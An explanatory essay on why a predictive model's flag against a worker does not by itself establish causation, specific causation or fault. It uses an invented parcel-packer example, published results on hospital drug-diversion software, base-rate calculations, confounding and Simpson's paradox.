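# When a predictive model singles out a worker: correlation, causation and the evidence blame requires

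## What is being asked when a model singles out a worker

Most workplaces record the work as it happens. A hospital logs each dose a nurse withdraws from the drug cabinet, a parcel depot scans every box, a school district files test scores by teacher, and a ride-hailing company stores the route and timing of each trip. These records are operational data, which an organisation produces in the course of its work rather than to answer a causal question. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that institutions usually collect data for administrative purposes. Much healthcare data, for instance, was collected to bill insurers.

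A predictive model uses patterns in past records to estimate something about a new case. Often the estimate is a risk score, the probability of some outcome given the features on record. The organisation chooses a threshold, and the software marks every case that scores above it. A flag is a model output that marks a worker, or a worker's transaction, as high-risk or abnormal. A manager who reads the flag may then form an adverse judgment, which is a belief or decision that counts against a person, from suspicion to dismissal.

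Software that manages workers is common. In a survey of employers by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, 90% of managers in the United States said their firms had adopted at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%. Countries differ far more in their use of software to punish workers. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports an OECD finding that 67% of American firms use software to help punish workers, compared with 4% of European firms. Most such tools involve no AI, but a fixed rule in a spreadsheet can also single out a worker, and it raises the same questions as a trained model.

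### Predicting an outcome and saying what would change it

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines predictive modelling as applying a statistical model or data-mining algorithm to data to predict new or future observations. Explanatory modelling uses statistical models to test causal explanations. Prediction requires only an association between the recorded features and the outcome, and Shmueli shows that a "wrong" model can predict better than the correct one.

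A standard example is that European regions with more storks tend to have higher birth rates, so a model that predicts births from storks will do well across those regions. In *Causal Foundation Models*, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) ask what happens when a government uses the same model to predict how doubling the number of storks would change the birth rate. The model can't answer this because it has learned nothing about the effect of changing the number of storks.

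Statisticians mark the difference in their notation. P(Y | T = t) is the probability of an outcome Y among the cases in which T had the value t. P(Y | do(T = t)) is the probability of Y if somebody intervened to set T to t. The two differ when something else influences both T and Y. For example, if doctors reserve an intensive treatment for their sickest patients, the patients who get it will do worse than average even if the treatment helps. More data of the same sort does not solve the problem. As Stith and colleagues explain, different causal mechanisms can generate exactly the same observational data, and only further assumptions or an intervention can distinguish them.

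Many decisions require no causal knowledge. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), contrast a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella with a policy maker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The first needs only a good forecast, since umbrellas have no effect on rain. The second needs to know whether dancing brings rain. Machine-learning methods suit the first kind of decision but are a poor guide to the second because of how they set their weights. Suppose the data give one variable a weight of 1, known almost exactly, and another a weight of 4, give or take 10. An analyst who cares only about forecasts will shrink that 4, perhaps to zero, because its noise hurts the forecast more than its information helps. Machine-learning methods choose the amount of shrinking by checking which version forecasts best on data held back from training, so the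 resulting weights aren't designed to estimate causal effects. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, state more generally that, given how researchers usually develop prediction models, neither the parameters nor the predictions should be interpreted causally.

*Causal Inference Isn't Special* (Fernández-Loría, 2025) disputes the sharp division between prediction and causal inference. It argues that causal inference is itself a kind of prediction, whose target is the outcome under a condition that did not occur. That seems right as far as it goes, but the difficulty then lies in checking the prediction. An ordinary forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome, whereas nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it.

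### Four questions about Dana

In an invented example, 3.7% of the parcels that Dana packs at a depot arrive damaged, against 1.8% for her colleagues. The depot trains a model on its scans and damage reports, and the model flags Dana. Assume that the records are accurate and that the model forecasts well, so that Dana's next thousand parcels will include more damaged ones than a colleague's next thousand. The flag then helps the depot decide how much to set aside for refunds, because that decision requires only a forecast, like the decision to carry an umbrella.

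Now a customer sends back a box with a smashed lamp inside. Dana packed it, and her manager has the flag on screen. The manager could be wondering about any of four things:

1. Does Dana cause the higher rate?
2. Did Dana cause this broken parcel?
3. Is the flag the right kind of evidence about Dana?
4. Was Dana at fault?

Whether Dana causes the higher rate is a question of general causation, the claim that a factor raises the rate of an outcome across many cases. To answer it, we would need to know how many of the same parcels would have arrived broken if colleagues had packed them. The 3.7% covers only the parcels Dana did pack, and if the depot tends to give her the glassware, the gap could appear even if she did nothing to cause it.

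Suppose, though, that she does contribute: she skimps on padding, and more parcels break as a result. She may still have had nothing to do with the lamp, which could have left the factory with a crack through its base. Whether she broke it is a question of specific causation, the claim that a factor brought about one particular outcome. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, separate the two with the case of Ann, who has a headache. In an imagined clinical trial, 30% of headaches clear within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it. If Ann is like the people in the trial, that is all she needs in order to decide whether to take a tablet. Suppose she takes one and the headache goes. Did the aspirin do it? Some people who take aspirin would have recovered anyway, and the trial cannot say whether Ann is one of them. Courts, Dawid and colleagues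 observe, mostly face the backward-looking question, while statisticians have mostly worked on the forward-looking one. A manager holding a broken lamp is in the court's position. (The independence runs the other way too. The most careful packer in the depot, with the lowest damage rate of anyone, can drop a box.)

Now suppose that Dana did break the lamp, by packing it loosely. The manager, who knows only the flag, concludes that she broke it and is correct. A manager who picked her name at random would also have been correct, so being right about what happened does not make the grounds good. The model computed Dana's score from earlier parcels, before the lamp reached her bench, and the score would have been the same if the delivery driver had dropped the box instead. Many philosophers hold that evidence of this sort, which they call naked statistical evidence, cannot support a finding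 against an individual, however high the probability it yields. Others think this objection is a prejudice against numbers. For now, the point is only that "did she do it?" and "does this show that she did it?" can have different answers.

In the final version of the case, the evidence is better. The depot fits shock sensors to its benches, and the model now flags single transactions. It flags the lamp because the sensor at Dana's bench registered a heavy jolt as she was closing the box, and the camera above shows the box falling from her hands to the floor. This is the right kind of evidence, and the footage also shows a colleague's trolley running into her from behind. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes nearly the same case, in which someone bumps into you and makes you drop something precious. You are angry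 with them until you learn that a third person pushed them, and then you are angry with the third person instead. The chapter concludes that a predictive system's criterion can forecast an outcome accurately and still leave open whether the person bears any moral responsibility for it, because that depends on why the outcome came about.

Psychologists who study how people assign blame draw similar distinctions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), summarising the classic theories, notes that causal involvement does not by itself establish responsibility, and that responsibility does not by itself establish blame, since mitigating facts can reduce blame without removing responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a formal treatment, using the example of a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and a dropped match. On its definition, both are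 causes whether either alone would have started the fire or both were needed, but the notion of responsibility distinguishes the two cases. Similarly, if the lamp broke only because the supplier's carton was flimsy and Dana's padding was thin, each is a cause, and calling Dana "the cause" leaves out how much depended on her.

### What a missing causal basis can mean

Dana might naturally reply that the flag has no causal basis. She could mean three different things by that, and the manager would have to do something different about each.

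She could mean that nobody has shown that she affects the damage rate. In the textbook chapter's example, a town's only shoe supplier sells running shoes in red below size 8 and in blue from size 8 up, and runners with bigger feet happen to be faster. A coach who picks runners in blue shoes will reliably get a fast team, though shoe colour doesn't affect anyone's speed. Dana's name in the depot's model might likewise predict damage without her having any effect on it. To answer this complaint, the manager has to compare her with colleagues who pack similar goods.

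Or she could accept that her packing raises the breakage rate but object that nobody has shown what broke this lamp. Comparing packers, however carefully, will not answer that objection. The manager needs to examine the lamp, the carton and what happened in transit.

The remaining complaint is about the evidence itself. A camera recording of a falling box exists because the box fell, whereas the breaking of the lamp did not cause the model's score, which was computed beforehand. Dana could make this complaint even if the depot had established her effect on the rate beyond dispute. She would have to drop it if the depot had a recording of the accident, although a recording of one accident is almost no evidence of her rate. Whether the event must cause the evidence in this way is contested. Arguments that confuse the three complaints usually go wrong, most often by treating a well-run comparison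 of damage rates as an answer to all three.

### Suspecting, believing, blaming, sanctioning

How much any of this matters depends on what the manager does next. To suspect Dana is to think that she may have broken the lamp and that the footage is worth checking, while to believe she broke it is to consider the matter settled and stop looking. Blame adds the judgement that she should have acted otherwise, so it involves fault, which suspicion and belief about the cause do not require. A sanction is something the depot does to her, such as giving her a warning, cutting her pay or dismissing her. These need not occur together. A manager who has watched the trolley hit Dana believes that she dropped the lamp but does not blame her. The depot can also end her contract over the 3.7% alone, while assuring her that nobody thinks she did anything wrong.

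Courts deal with the corresponding problem through standards of proof. Ross's *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024) defines a standard of proof as a rule for when the evidence is strong enough for a positive judgment, such as a finding of guilt. Police in the United Kingdom need reasonable grounds for suspicion to stop and search someone, most civil claims succeed on the balance of probabilities, roughly "more likely than not", and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out one common reading of these standards, as probability thresholds that reflect how bad each kind of error is. On this reading, if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9.

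But a standard of proof always applies to a particular claim. In a criminal trial, Ross explains, the prosecution must normally prove both the prohibited act and the accompanying state of mind, each beyond reasonable doubt. Being 95% sure that Dana's parcels break more often than her colleagues' does not make a depot 95% sure that she broke the lamp, let alone that she was careless with it.

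## What a flag says and what it leaves out

A published accuracy figure also applies to a particular claim, which is often not the one a manager has in mind. American hospitals use software to look for drug diversion, the theft of drugs by staff. Enough has been published about one program, Flowlytics, to follow a record from the drug cabinet to the flag. Knight, May and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, tested it on data from ten hospitals in four health systems. The data end no later than 2020 and the product has since changed owner and name, so the results don't describe current software. Knight was chief executive of Invistics, the company that made Flowlytics, and May worked there too. According to Svirnovskiy (2024), in *Drugs stolen from hospitals remains a stubborn problem*, the US National Institute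 on Drug Abuse gave the company more than $2.1 million to develop the system.

### From the cabinet to the flag

When a nurse takes a vial of fentanyl from an automated cabinet, the cabinet logs the nurse, the drug, the amount and the time. The patient's chart should show how much the patient received. The nurse should return anything left over to the cabinet or "waste" it, which means destroying it in front of a witness and having both of them sign. The amounts given, returned and wasted should add up to the amount taken. Before the software arrived, an investigator who suspected a nurse checked this by hand, which took 4 to 20 hours.

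Knight and colleagues merged records from as many as five systems at each hospital: patient charts, drug cabinets, the central pharmacy's inventory, wholesaler purchases and the staff time clock. Matching people across systems took effort because a nurse might appear under a married name in one and a maiden name in another. The team then computed the model's features from the merged records. These included a disposal more than four hours after the withdrawal, a withdrawal with no dose on the patient's chart, a full dose wasted, several doses wasted together, and a hand-over of the drug between colleagues.

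Each flagged feature is consistent with theft. A late disposal gives a thief time to swap the drug for saline, but a nurse who spends four hours with a patient in crisis will also dispose of the leftover drug late. The features describe the paperwork, which depends partly on trust. *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals*, a study at a San Francisco veterans' hospital, describes the disposal of these drugs as an "honor system".

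The model was supervised, meaning it learned from examples already labeled with what the team treated as the right answer. It gave every transaction a risk score, and the software flagged those that scored high.

### What the 96.3% measures

On its test data, the model had 96.3% accuracy, 96.6% sensitivity (the share of positive cases it flagged) and 95.9% specificity (the share of negative cases it did not flag). The positive cases were transactions that a rule had marked as high-risk, not confirmed thefts.

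Knight and colleagues first surveyed experienced investigators, asking them to rank the features by how suspicious they were, and used the rankings to label transactions. The model's accuracy was high, but they concede that this was largely because it had overfitted to the survey. They then replaced the survey with a simpler rule that labelled transactions in the 98th percentile as high-risk. The model trained on 60% of the sample, and the accuracy figures measure how often it agreed with the rule on the other 40%.

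A label of this kind is a proxy, a recorded stand-in for what one wants to predict. Proxies are often unavoidable, and this one had an obvious motive, since confirmed thefts are rare and a model needs many examples. But the rule marks about 2% of transactions as "high-risk" whatever the staff are doing. It would do so even in a hospital with no thieves, and a model could score 96.3% there too. If a thief kept tidy records, the rule would label the thief's transactions low-risk, and the model would gain accuracy by doing the same.

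Something like half of the test transactions must have carried the high-risk label, though rounding in the published figures allows anything from 43% to 71%. This follows because overall accuracy (96.3%) is an average of sensitivity (96.6%) and specificity (95.9%), weighted by the shares of positive and negative cases, and it lies a little past their midpoint. That fits the team's account of oversampling, in which they deliberately gave the model extra high-risk examples to learn from. On an ordinary ward, only about 2% of transactions would meet the rule. Of 10,000 transactions, 200 would then be high-risk. The model would flag 193 of them, along with 402 of the other 9,800, so only about a third of the flags would match even the rule.

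Other people tend to leave out these qualifications when they quote the figure. Wolters Kluwer (2022), the software's current owner, advertises an "astounding 96.3% accuracy rate" in identifying transactions with a high risk of diversion, which is literally correct but easy to misread. The medical article *Perioperative Opioid Usage Monitoring and Waste* credits the method with more than 95% accuracy, specificity and sensitivity, right after describing how it detects known thefts.

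### Finding all 22

A second test did involve real thefts. Three of the four health systems listed a total of 22 nurses whom they had already caught by other means. The researchers had kept these cases out of the training data and did not know which nurses they were. They ran the model on 8 to 24 months of old records, covering 27.9 million transactions by 19,037 nursing staff and about 1,800 pharmacy and anaesthesia staff. The model flagged at least one transaction by each of the 22 nurses. The first flag came a median of 74 days before the hospital began to investigate, with a range of 7 to 579 days.

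This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single flagged transaction was enough to count as detection. The dataset holds about 1,300 transactions per clinician. If a program flagged 2% of them at random, a clinician with 1,300 transactions would get about 26 flags, and even one with only 100 transactions would have an 87% chance of at least one. On average, the first flag would come at the fiftieth transaction. Random flagging could therefore also be expected to "detect" nearly all of the 22, mostly well before the hospital did.

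Piedmont Healthcare supplied nine of the cases, and its records began in January 2015. The software first flagged one of the nine nurses at 12:36 a.m. on New Year's Day, and it had flagged three more by 21 January. Perhaps all four were already stealing. Knight and colleagues suggest that earlier data might have led to even earlier detection in the New Year's Day case. But alerts may also have been so common that any busy nurse would have had one within weeks, in which case the length of the lead mostly reflects how far back the records went.

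Knight and colleagues do not report how soon and how often the software flagged the nurses who were not on the list, which we would need to know to tell the two apart. They write that they "tested sensitivity, not specificity" and that they were working on a version that would produce fewer alerts than the 98th percentile had. The flags were probably better than random, since a thief's records often fail to add up, but the test could not show how much better.

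### From a flag to a probability

What a manager wants to know about a flagged nurse is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have in fact done what the flag is taken to show. It depends on the sensitivity and specificity, but also on the base rate, the share of people who have done it before anyone considers a flag. Bayes' theorem gives

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

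The published rates can illustrate this, though the results don't show the software's real performance. The rates are per transaction and measured against the percentile rule, but this example treats them as rates per nurse, measured against theft. The three systems that reported cases had 11,541 nursing staff in total, of whom 22 were known thieves, a base rate of 0.19%. The software would flag 21 of the 22, along with 472 (4.1%) of the other 11,519. About 4% of the 493 flagged nurses would be thieves.

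A flag multiplies the odds of theft by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.966 ÷ 0.041, or about 24. This is substantial evidence, but the odds began at about 1 to 524, so the flag raises them only to about 1 to 22.

The weak point in the calculation is the base rate, because 22 counts only the thieves whom the hospitals had caught, and Knight and colleagues believe that most go undetected. Nobody has a good figure. Svirnovskiy reports that roughly 1% of health workers steal medicine, and the San Francisco study cites estimates of 1% to 8%. InvestigateWest's *Oregon patients needed fentanyl but got tap water* puts the upper estimate at 1 in 10 while noting that there are no good data. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, a June 2026 article by the health newsroom KFF Health News, cites an estimate that as many as 15% have diverted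 drugs at least once. With the same sensitivity and specificity throughout, the answers are:

| Base rate | Where the figure comes from | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | Known cases in Knight and colleagues | 4% |
| 1% | Svirnovskiy | 19% |
| 8% | Upper end of the range in *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals* | 67% |
| 10% | Upper estimate in InvestigateWest | 72% |
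| 15% | Upper estimate in CBS News | 81% |

The same flag from the same software could therefore mean that the nurse is almost certainly honest or that the nurse is probably a thief, and the manager cannot tell from the flag which row to use. The rows also count different groups. The 15% covers anyone who has ever diverted a drug, perhaps once and years ago, whereas the 22 were people whom their hospitals had caught within periods of 8 to 24 months. A manager therefore cannot take 81% as the chance that a nurse is stealing now.

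Better software would help, but its specificity would have to be about 99.98% for nine in ten flagged nurses to be thieves at the lowest base rate. At that level, it would flag only two or three honest nurses out of 11,519.

### What investigators find

False-alarm rates per clinician are hard to find, even for newer systems. The closest available figures come from a competitor, Bluesight, whose monitoring program ControlCheck runs in more than 1,500 hospitals. Its *2025 Diversion Trends Report* (2025) gives the outcomes of investigations that hospitals opened between September 2018 and the end of 2024. Hospitals opened 17,466 of them because of the software's data, and 5% of those that had closed ended in confirmed diversion. Another 13,879 were routine reviews of staff with no particular trigger, and 2% ended in confirmed diversion. The figure was 30% when a patient or colleague had reported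 someone.

The 5% happens to be close to the 4% in the first row of the table, but this is a coincidence and should not reassure anyone about the calculation. Bluesight counts investigations, which hospital staff open after looking at the data, so some false alarms have presumably dropped out already. "Confirmed" is also a loose term, since it covers any case in which the hospital disciplined the person after an internal investigation. (Only 9% of self-reports led to a confirmation, which is odd if people were reporting their own thefts. Perhaps many were owning up to charting mistakes.)

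The comparison with routine reviews is more informative. If investigators confirm theft in roughly 2% of cases where nothing has pointed to a particular person, then a data flag raises the odds of a confirmed theft by a factor of about 2.6, far less than 24. Even that figure may overstate how well the software identifies theft, because investigators spent an average of 63 days on the flagged cases and 35 on the routine ones, and longer investigations tend to find more. It may also understate it, if hospitals choose whom to review routinely with some care. Either way, about 19 in 20 of the closed investigations that began with the software's data ended without a confirmed theft.

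Such programs mostly pick up bad record-keeping. Of the 266 million transactions in Bluesight's data, 6% had amounts that did not match. Hospitals attributed about half of these mismatches to incorrect entries, such as the wrong patient or the wrong drug, and most of the rest to late or missing entries. There were roughly 10,000 mismatches for every confirmed case of diversion, although one thief can cause many mismatches. *Study to assess the impact of analytics software* (Carollo, Mullet and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in an operating department before and after it adopted such a program. Charting discrepancies rose from 8.8 to 12.5 per 100 operations, and the analyst needed less time to review each case. This helps a hospital that wants accurate records, but it does not show whether the program found more thieves, because discrepancies can occur without theft.

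Sometimes the mistake comes from the software's inputs. Karen Kobelski, a vice president at Wolters Kluwer, told DHInsights that a false positive can arise when the cabinet and the patient's record label the same drug differently, and that this can harm the person wrongly accused. Outsiders cannot easily establish how often this happens because, as CBS News reports, hospitals do not have to disclose that they use such software or tell anyone when it fails.

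### When verdicts become labels

At the hospitals in the 2022 study, investigators record whether each flag they look into was accurate, and their assessments become part of the training data for later versions of the model. This is clearly an improvement in one respect, because the percentile rule used no information about theft, whereas an investigator can interview the nurse or ask for a drug test. Knight and colleagues cite an estimate from the Mayo Clinic that about 75% of investigations into suspected diversion end in a confession. A model trained on these assessments can learn that some unusual patterns are harmless.

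The model will have more trouble learning about the thefts it misses. Investigators give verdicts only on flagged transactions, so an unflagged theft may well be labeled normal in the training data. This can distort the model even if investigators make no mistakes. Imagine a hospital with 1,000 day nurses and 1,000 night nurses, and 20 thieves in each group. The first model gives a lot of weight to late disposals, which are more common at night because there are fewer witnesses. It flags 10 of the night thieves and 5 of the day thieves, and investigators correctly confirm all 15. The new labels show twice as much theft at night. A model retrained on them may learn to treat night work itself as suspicious. If it does, investigators will look even harder at the night staff in the next round.

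Verdicts can also be wrong. An investigator who opens a file because the software rated a nurse high-risk may read an ambiguous gap in the records as theft. If the hospital disciplines the nurse and counts that as confirmation, it is confirming the model's flag with a verdict that the flag influenced. Agreement between the model and the investigators is then poor evidence that either is right.

One remedy is to investigate some people the software has not flagged, preferably chosen at random, and to use those verdicts too. Bluesight's routine reviews show that hospitals already do something close to this on a large scale.

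A miss can also come to light without such a review, as one did in Tennessee. In June 2025, anaesthesia staff at Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, noticed that a nurse in the surgery centre was slurring words, swaying and struggling to stay awake. The nurse failed a drug test, lost the job, and later admitted to having taken leftover fentanyl since March, at first once or twice a week and by June every day. The hospital used Sentri7, the program formerly called Flowlytics. According to a state nursing board order that CBS News described in June 2026, an audit of those four months found about five times when the software failed to flag missing drugs, as well as other inconsistencies it should have caught.

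Why Sentri7 failed is in dispute. According to the board's order, the software was in its "initial learning phase" at the hospital. A Wolters Kluwer executive, speaking generally, told reporters that there is no such phase, because the company trains the software on nine to twelve months of a hospital's past data when installing it. One outside consultant suspected user error. Jacob Smith, a pharmacist in charge of drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, offered another explanation. In Smith's experience, these programs work well in emergency rooms and intensive care but less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and chart drugs differently.

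One missed thief is not enough to estimate a miss rate, but the case fits badly with the impression that 22 out of 22 leaves. The person in Tennessee was a nurse anaesthetist, and the 2022 study had left anaesthesia for future research. Hospitals had also caught all 22 nurses in the study by older methods, including asking staff to report colleagues who seemed impaired, so the test cannot show how well the software detects thieves whom nobody has noticed. A manager at Erlanger who assumed that all was well because there was no flag would have been wrong for four months.

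### What an explanation of the score explains

A manager who sees a flag may reasonably ask what produced it. Feature attribution methods are meant to answer this question by dividing the model's score among its input features. The best-known methods use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added to the model, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

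Suppose that a model scores an ordinary withdrawal at 10 points, one with late disposal at 20, one with no dose on the chart at 30, and one with both at 70. A nurse has scored 70, and the manager wants to know how the extra 60 points arose. Late disposal adds 10 points if it is counted first (from 10 to 20) and 40 if it is counted second (from 30 to 70). Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 25. The missing chart entry adds 20 or 50, so its Shapley value is 35. The two values sum to the extra 60 points.

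This breakdown is useful for checking the model. If the largest contribution came from a drug name that two systems spell differently, the manager would know to drop the matter. But the 25 points only describe how the score was calculated. They do not show that late disposals have anything to do with theft, because the method does not test whether the model is any good. Applied to the earlier model that predicted births from storks, it would attribute the entire forecast to storks.

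The values also do not show why this disposal was late. The nurse may have been stealing, may have been unable to find a witness, or may regularly look after the sickest patients on the ward, who leave less time for paperwork. If the model has no record of how sick the patients were, no breakdown of the score can separate the effect of the nurse's assignments from the nurse's own conduct.

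## Confounding: when the work, not the worker, explains the pattern

Confounding makes it hard to separate the effects of a nurse's assignments from those of the nurse's conduct. A confounder affects both which worker is present and how things turn out, which makes the two correlate. In *When Numbers Mislead Us*, Charpentier (2025) gives the example of nurses who mostly care for the sickest patients. They are present at more deaths without being at fault, because the severity of a patient's illness influences both who cares for the patient and whether the patient dies.

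A causal graph can show this with three labels, "type of goods", "packer" and "damage", and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. At Dana's depot, an arrow runs from the goods to the packer, because the supervisor sends most of the glassware to her bench. Another runs from the goods to the damage, because glass breaks more easily than books. The manager wants to know whether there is also an arrow from the packer to the damage. Even without one, Dana's name would correlate with breakage, because the two are connected through the goods. A connection like this, which reaches the packer through an arrow pointing into it, is called a back-door path.

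### Dana's parcels by type

Sorting the depot's parcels into fragile and standard goods changes the picture:

| Goods | Packed by Dana | Damaged | Rate | Packed by colleagues | Damaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% |
| Standard | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 8,000 | 80 | 1.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 37 | 3.7% | 10,000 | 180 | 1.8% |

Dana has a lower damage rate than her colleagues on both fragile and standard goods, yet her overall rate is about twice theirs because four-fifths of her parcels are fragile, against one-fifth of theirs. This is Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Each overall rate is a weighted average. Dana's is 0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 3.7%, and her colleagues' is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. The supervisor may even have given her more fragile parcels because she handles them well,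 in which case being trusted with them raised her overall rate.

Complete reversals are probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) cites simulations in which they occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. But depots do not assign glassware at random, so that rate may not apply to them. Confounding can also do serious harm without reversing a pattern. If Dana actually raised breakage by a tenth, a manager who believed she doubled it would still be badly wrong.

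### Giving everyone the same parcels

Adjustment means comparing workers within groups of similar tasks, or using an equivalent formula, to remove the effect of measured confounders. The table already compares like with like, but a manager may want one number per packer. To get it, the depot can work out how each would do with the same mix of goods:

1. Choose a mix. The whole depot handled 11,000 parcels, of which 2,800 were fragile and 8,200 standard.
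2. Apply Dana's rates to it. She would damage 4.5% of 2,800 and 0.5% of 8,200, which is 126 + 41 = 167 parcels, or 1.5%.
3. Apply her colleagues' rates. They would damage 140 + 82 = 222 parcels, or 2.0%.

Dana's rate was 2.06 times her colleagues' before the adjustment and is 0.75 times theirs after it. In the notation for interventions, the calculation is

P(damage | do(packer)) = Σ P(damage | packer, type) × P(type),

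where the sum runs over the types of goods. The formula gives the packer's causal effect only if the type of goods blocks every back-door path and the packer does not affect the type.

Susmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Robust Nonparametric Efficient Estimation for Provider Evaluation*, call this direct standardisation. They study clinics rather than packers, and treat the comparison as a causal question about how patients would have fared with a different provider. The method becomes unreliable when a provider never treats some kinds of patient. Similarly, if Dana packed only glass, any estimate of her results with books would be guesswork.

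Indirect standardisation instead compares Dana's breakages with the number expected if her colleagues had packed the same parcels. At their rates, her 800 fragile and 200 standard parcels would have produced 40 + 2 = 42 breakages. She had 37, a ratio of 0.88. This method requires no guesses about parcels she never handles, but it is a poor way to rank workers. If Eli had exactly Dana's rates, 4.5% and 0.5%, but packed 200 fragile and 800 standard parcels, he would break 13 where his colleagues would break 18, a ratio of 0.72. He would look better than Dana although the two are equally careful. In *Comparing causal parameters with many treatments and positivity violations*, McClean, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a rule for fair comparisons that indirect standardisation violates: if two providers do equally well with every kind of patient, their scores should be equal.

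The adjustment removes the reason for thinking Dana worse than her colleagues, but neither calculation shows that she is better. If she were just as careful as they are, she would still have about a one in four chance of breaking 37 or fewer of these parcels. Her rate on standard goods rests on a single breakage. Analysts who compare clinics often pull each clinic's estimate towards the average, as *Asymptotically Efficient Data-adaptive Penalized Shrinkage Estimation with Application to Causal Inference* (2025) does for readmissions among dialysis patients. Doing the same here would move Dana's 0.75 much of the way back to 1.

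### Why an accurate model can hide the problem

Suppose the depot's scans record who packed each box but not what was in it. A model trained on them will predict more breakages for Dana's parcels because her name is a proxy for fragile contents. The model also passes when the depot tests it on parcels held back from training, because four-fifths of Dana's parcels in that sample are fragile too, and about 3.7% of her parcels break.

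The mistake would show only if the work changed. If the supervisor gave Dana 200 fragile and 800 standard parcels, she would break about 13, but the model would still forecast 37. Testing the model on parcels from the old arrangement cannot reveal this, yet models are usually tested that way. Liu and colleagues observe that developers mostly benchmark risk models on predictive accuracy.

Accuracy can even be a reason not to adjust for the work people are assigned. *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) presents a model that uses Chicago police records to predict which officers will have a complaint of on-duty misconduct upheld by investigators in the next two years. A common worry is that such models simply pick out officers who do a lot of police work in difficult places. Assignment in Chicago is not random. *Police Officer Assignment and Neighborhood Crime*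 (Ba, Bayer and colleagues, 2021) shows that officers bid for districts by seniority, which sends more experienced officers to richer and less violent neighbourhoods.

Stoddard and colleagues therefore estimated the risk score expected from each officer's unit, role and activity, such as arrests and stops, and subtracted it from the officer's actual score. These factors accounted for 41% of the variation in on-duty scores. The adjusted scores still flagged 70% of the officers the original model had flagged. Stoddard and colleagues conclude that adjusting does very little. Where the two versions disagreed, the original predicted misconduct more accurately.

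That answer works well for a department deciding whom to offer extra training, because the department needs a forecast. It works less well for the three in ten flagged officers who lose the flag after adjustment. If a violent district produces more complaints no matter who patrols it, a model that includes the district will forecast better, but the improvement has nothing to do with the officer. Stoddard and colleagues cite an earlier study with better evidence about the officers themselves. In that study, high-risk officers who moved to a new district continued to attract complaints at higher rates.

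### What the records leave out

The adjusted comparison at the depot assumes that the depot has measured every confounder, so that among fragile parcels, nothing else affects both who packs a parcel and whether it breaks. But "fragile" might cover both wine glasses and chandeliers. If the chandeliers all go to one bench, whoever works there will look careless even after the adjustment, and the records contain no sign of the error. No amount of data on the measured confounders can confirm that there are no others.

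Omitting a variable with even a small effect can reverse the sign of an estimate. *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examines whether programming language affects code quality, with programmer skill as the hidden confounder. The estimated effect of language was −0.052. Given a plausible difference in skill between users of the two languages, an effect of skill on quality of just 0.034 would have reversed the estimate's sign.

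Comparing a person's work at different times removes many hidden differences between people. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026), a study of engineers who use an AI coding assistant, compares each engineer's output across weeks with more and less use of the tool. Ability, experience, role and coding style can't explain the differences between those weeks, as long as they stay constant. This suits a study of a tool, but it is a problem for a manager judging Dana, because the comparison also removes the effect of her constant habits. It could show whether breakages rose when the depot moved her to a new bench, but not whether she is more careless than her colleagues.

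### Adjusting away the fault

Adjusting for every possible confounder on record can hide a worker's real effect, because some of those variables depend on what the worker does. Suppose a packer, Finn, handles the same goods as his colleagues but skimps on padding in 60% of boxes, compared with 10% for them. Thinly padded boxes break 6% of the time and well-padded ones 1%, whoever packs them, so Finn's overall breakage rate is 4% and his colleagues' is 1.5%. An analyst who adjusts for padding will find no difference between Finn and his colleagues, because the adjustment removes the effect of his skimping.

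Padding here is a mediator, a step on the causal path from the packer to the damage. A table of Finn's figures would look just like one produced by a confounder, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an analyst cannot distinguish the two from statistics alone. The analyst also has to know that packers choose the padding and that the supervisor assigns the goods.

Adjusting for a variable can change the question an estimate answers without making the estimate wrong. The Copilot study holds coding time constant, so it estimates whether engineers produce more for the same effort. If the assistant also saves time, the estimate leaves that benefit out, as the study acknowledges. A depot manager could likewise ask whether Finn breaks more boxes than other packers who use as little padding. He doesn't, but few managers would be interested in that comparison.

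Many variables depend partly on the worker and partly on circumstances. Perhaps Finn skimps on padding, but his bench also gets fewer deliveries of it. Adjusting for padding then hides the effect of his skimping, while leaving it out attributes the effect of the missing deliveries to him. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) examines this dilemma in studies that track changes over time. It shows that both including and dropping such a variable are hard to justify, because each avoids bias only if the variable was not a problem to begin with.

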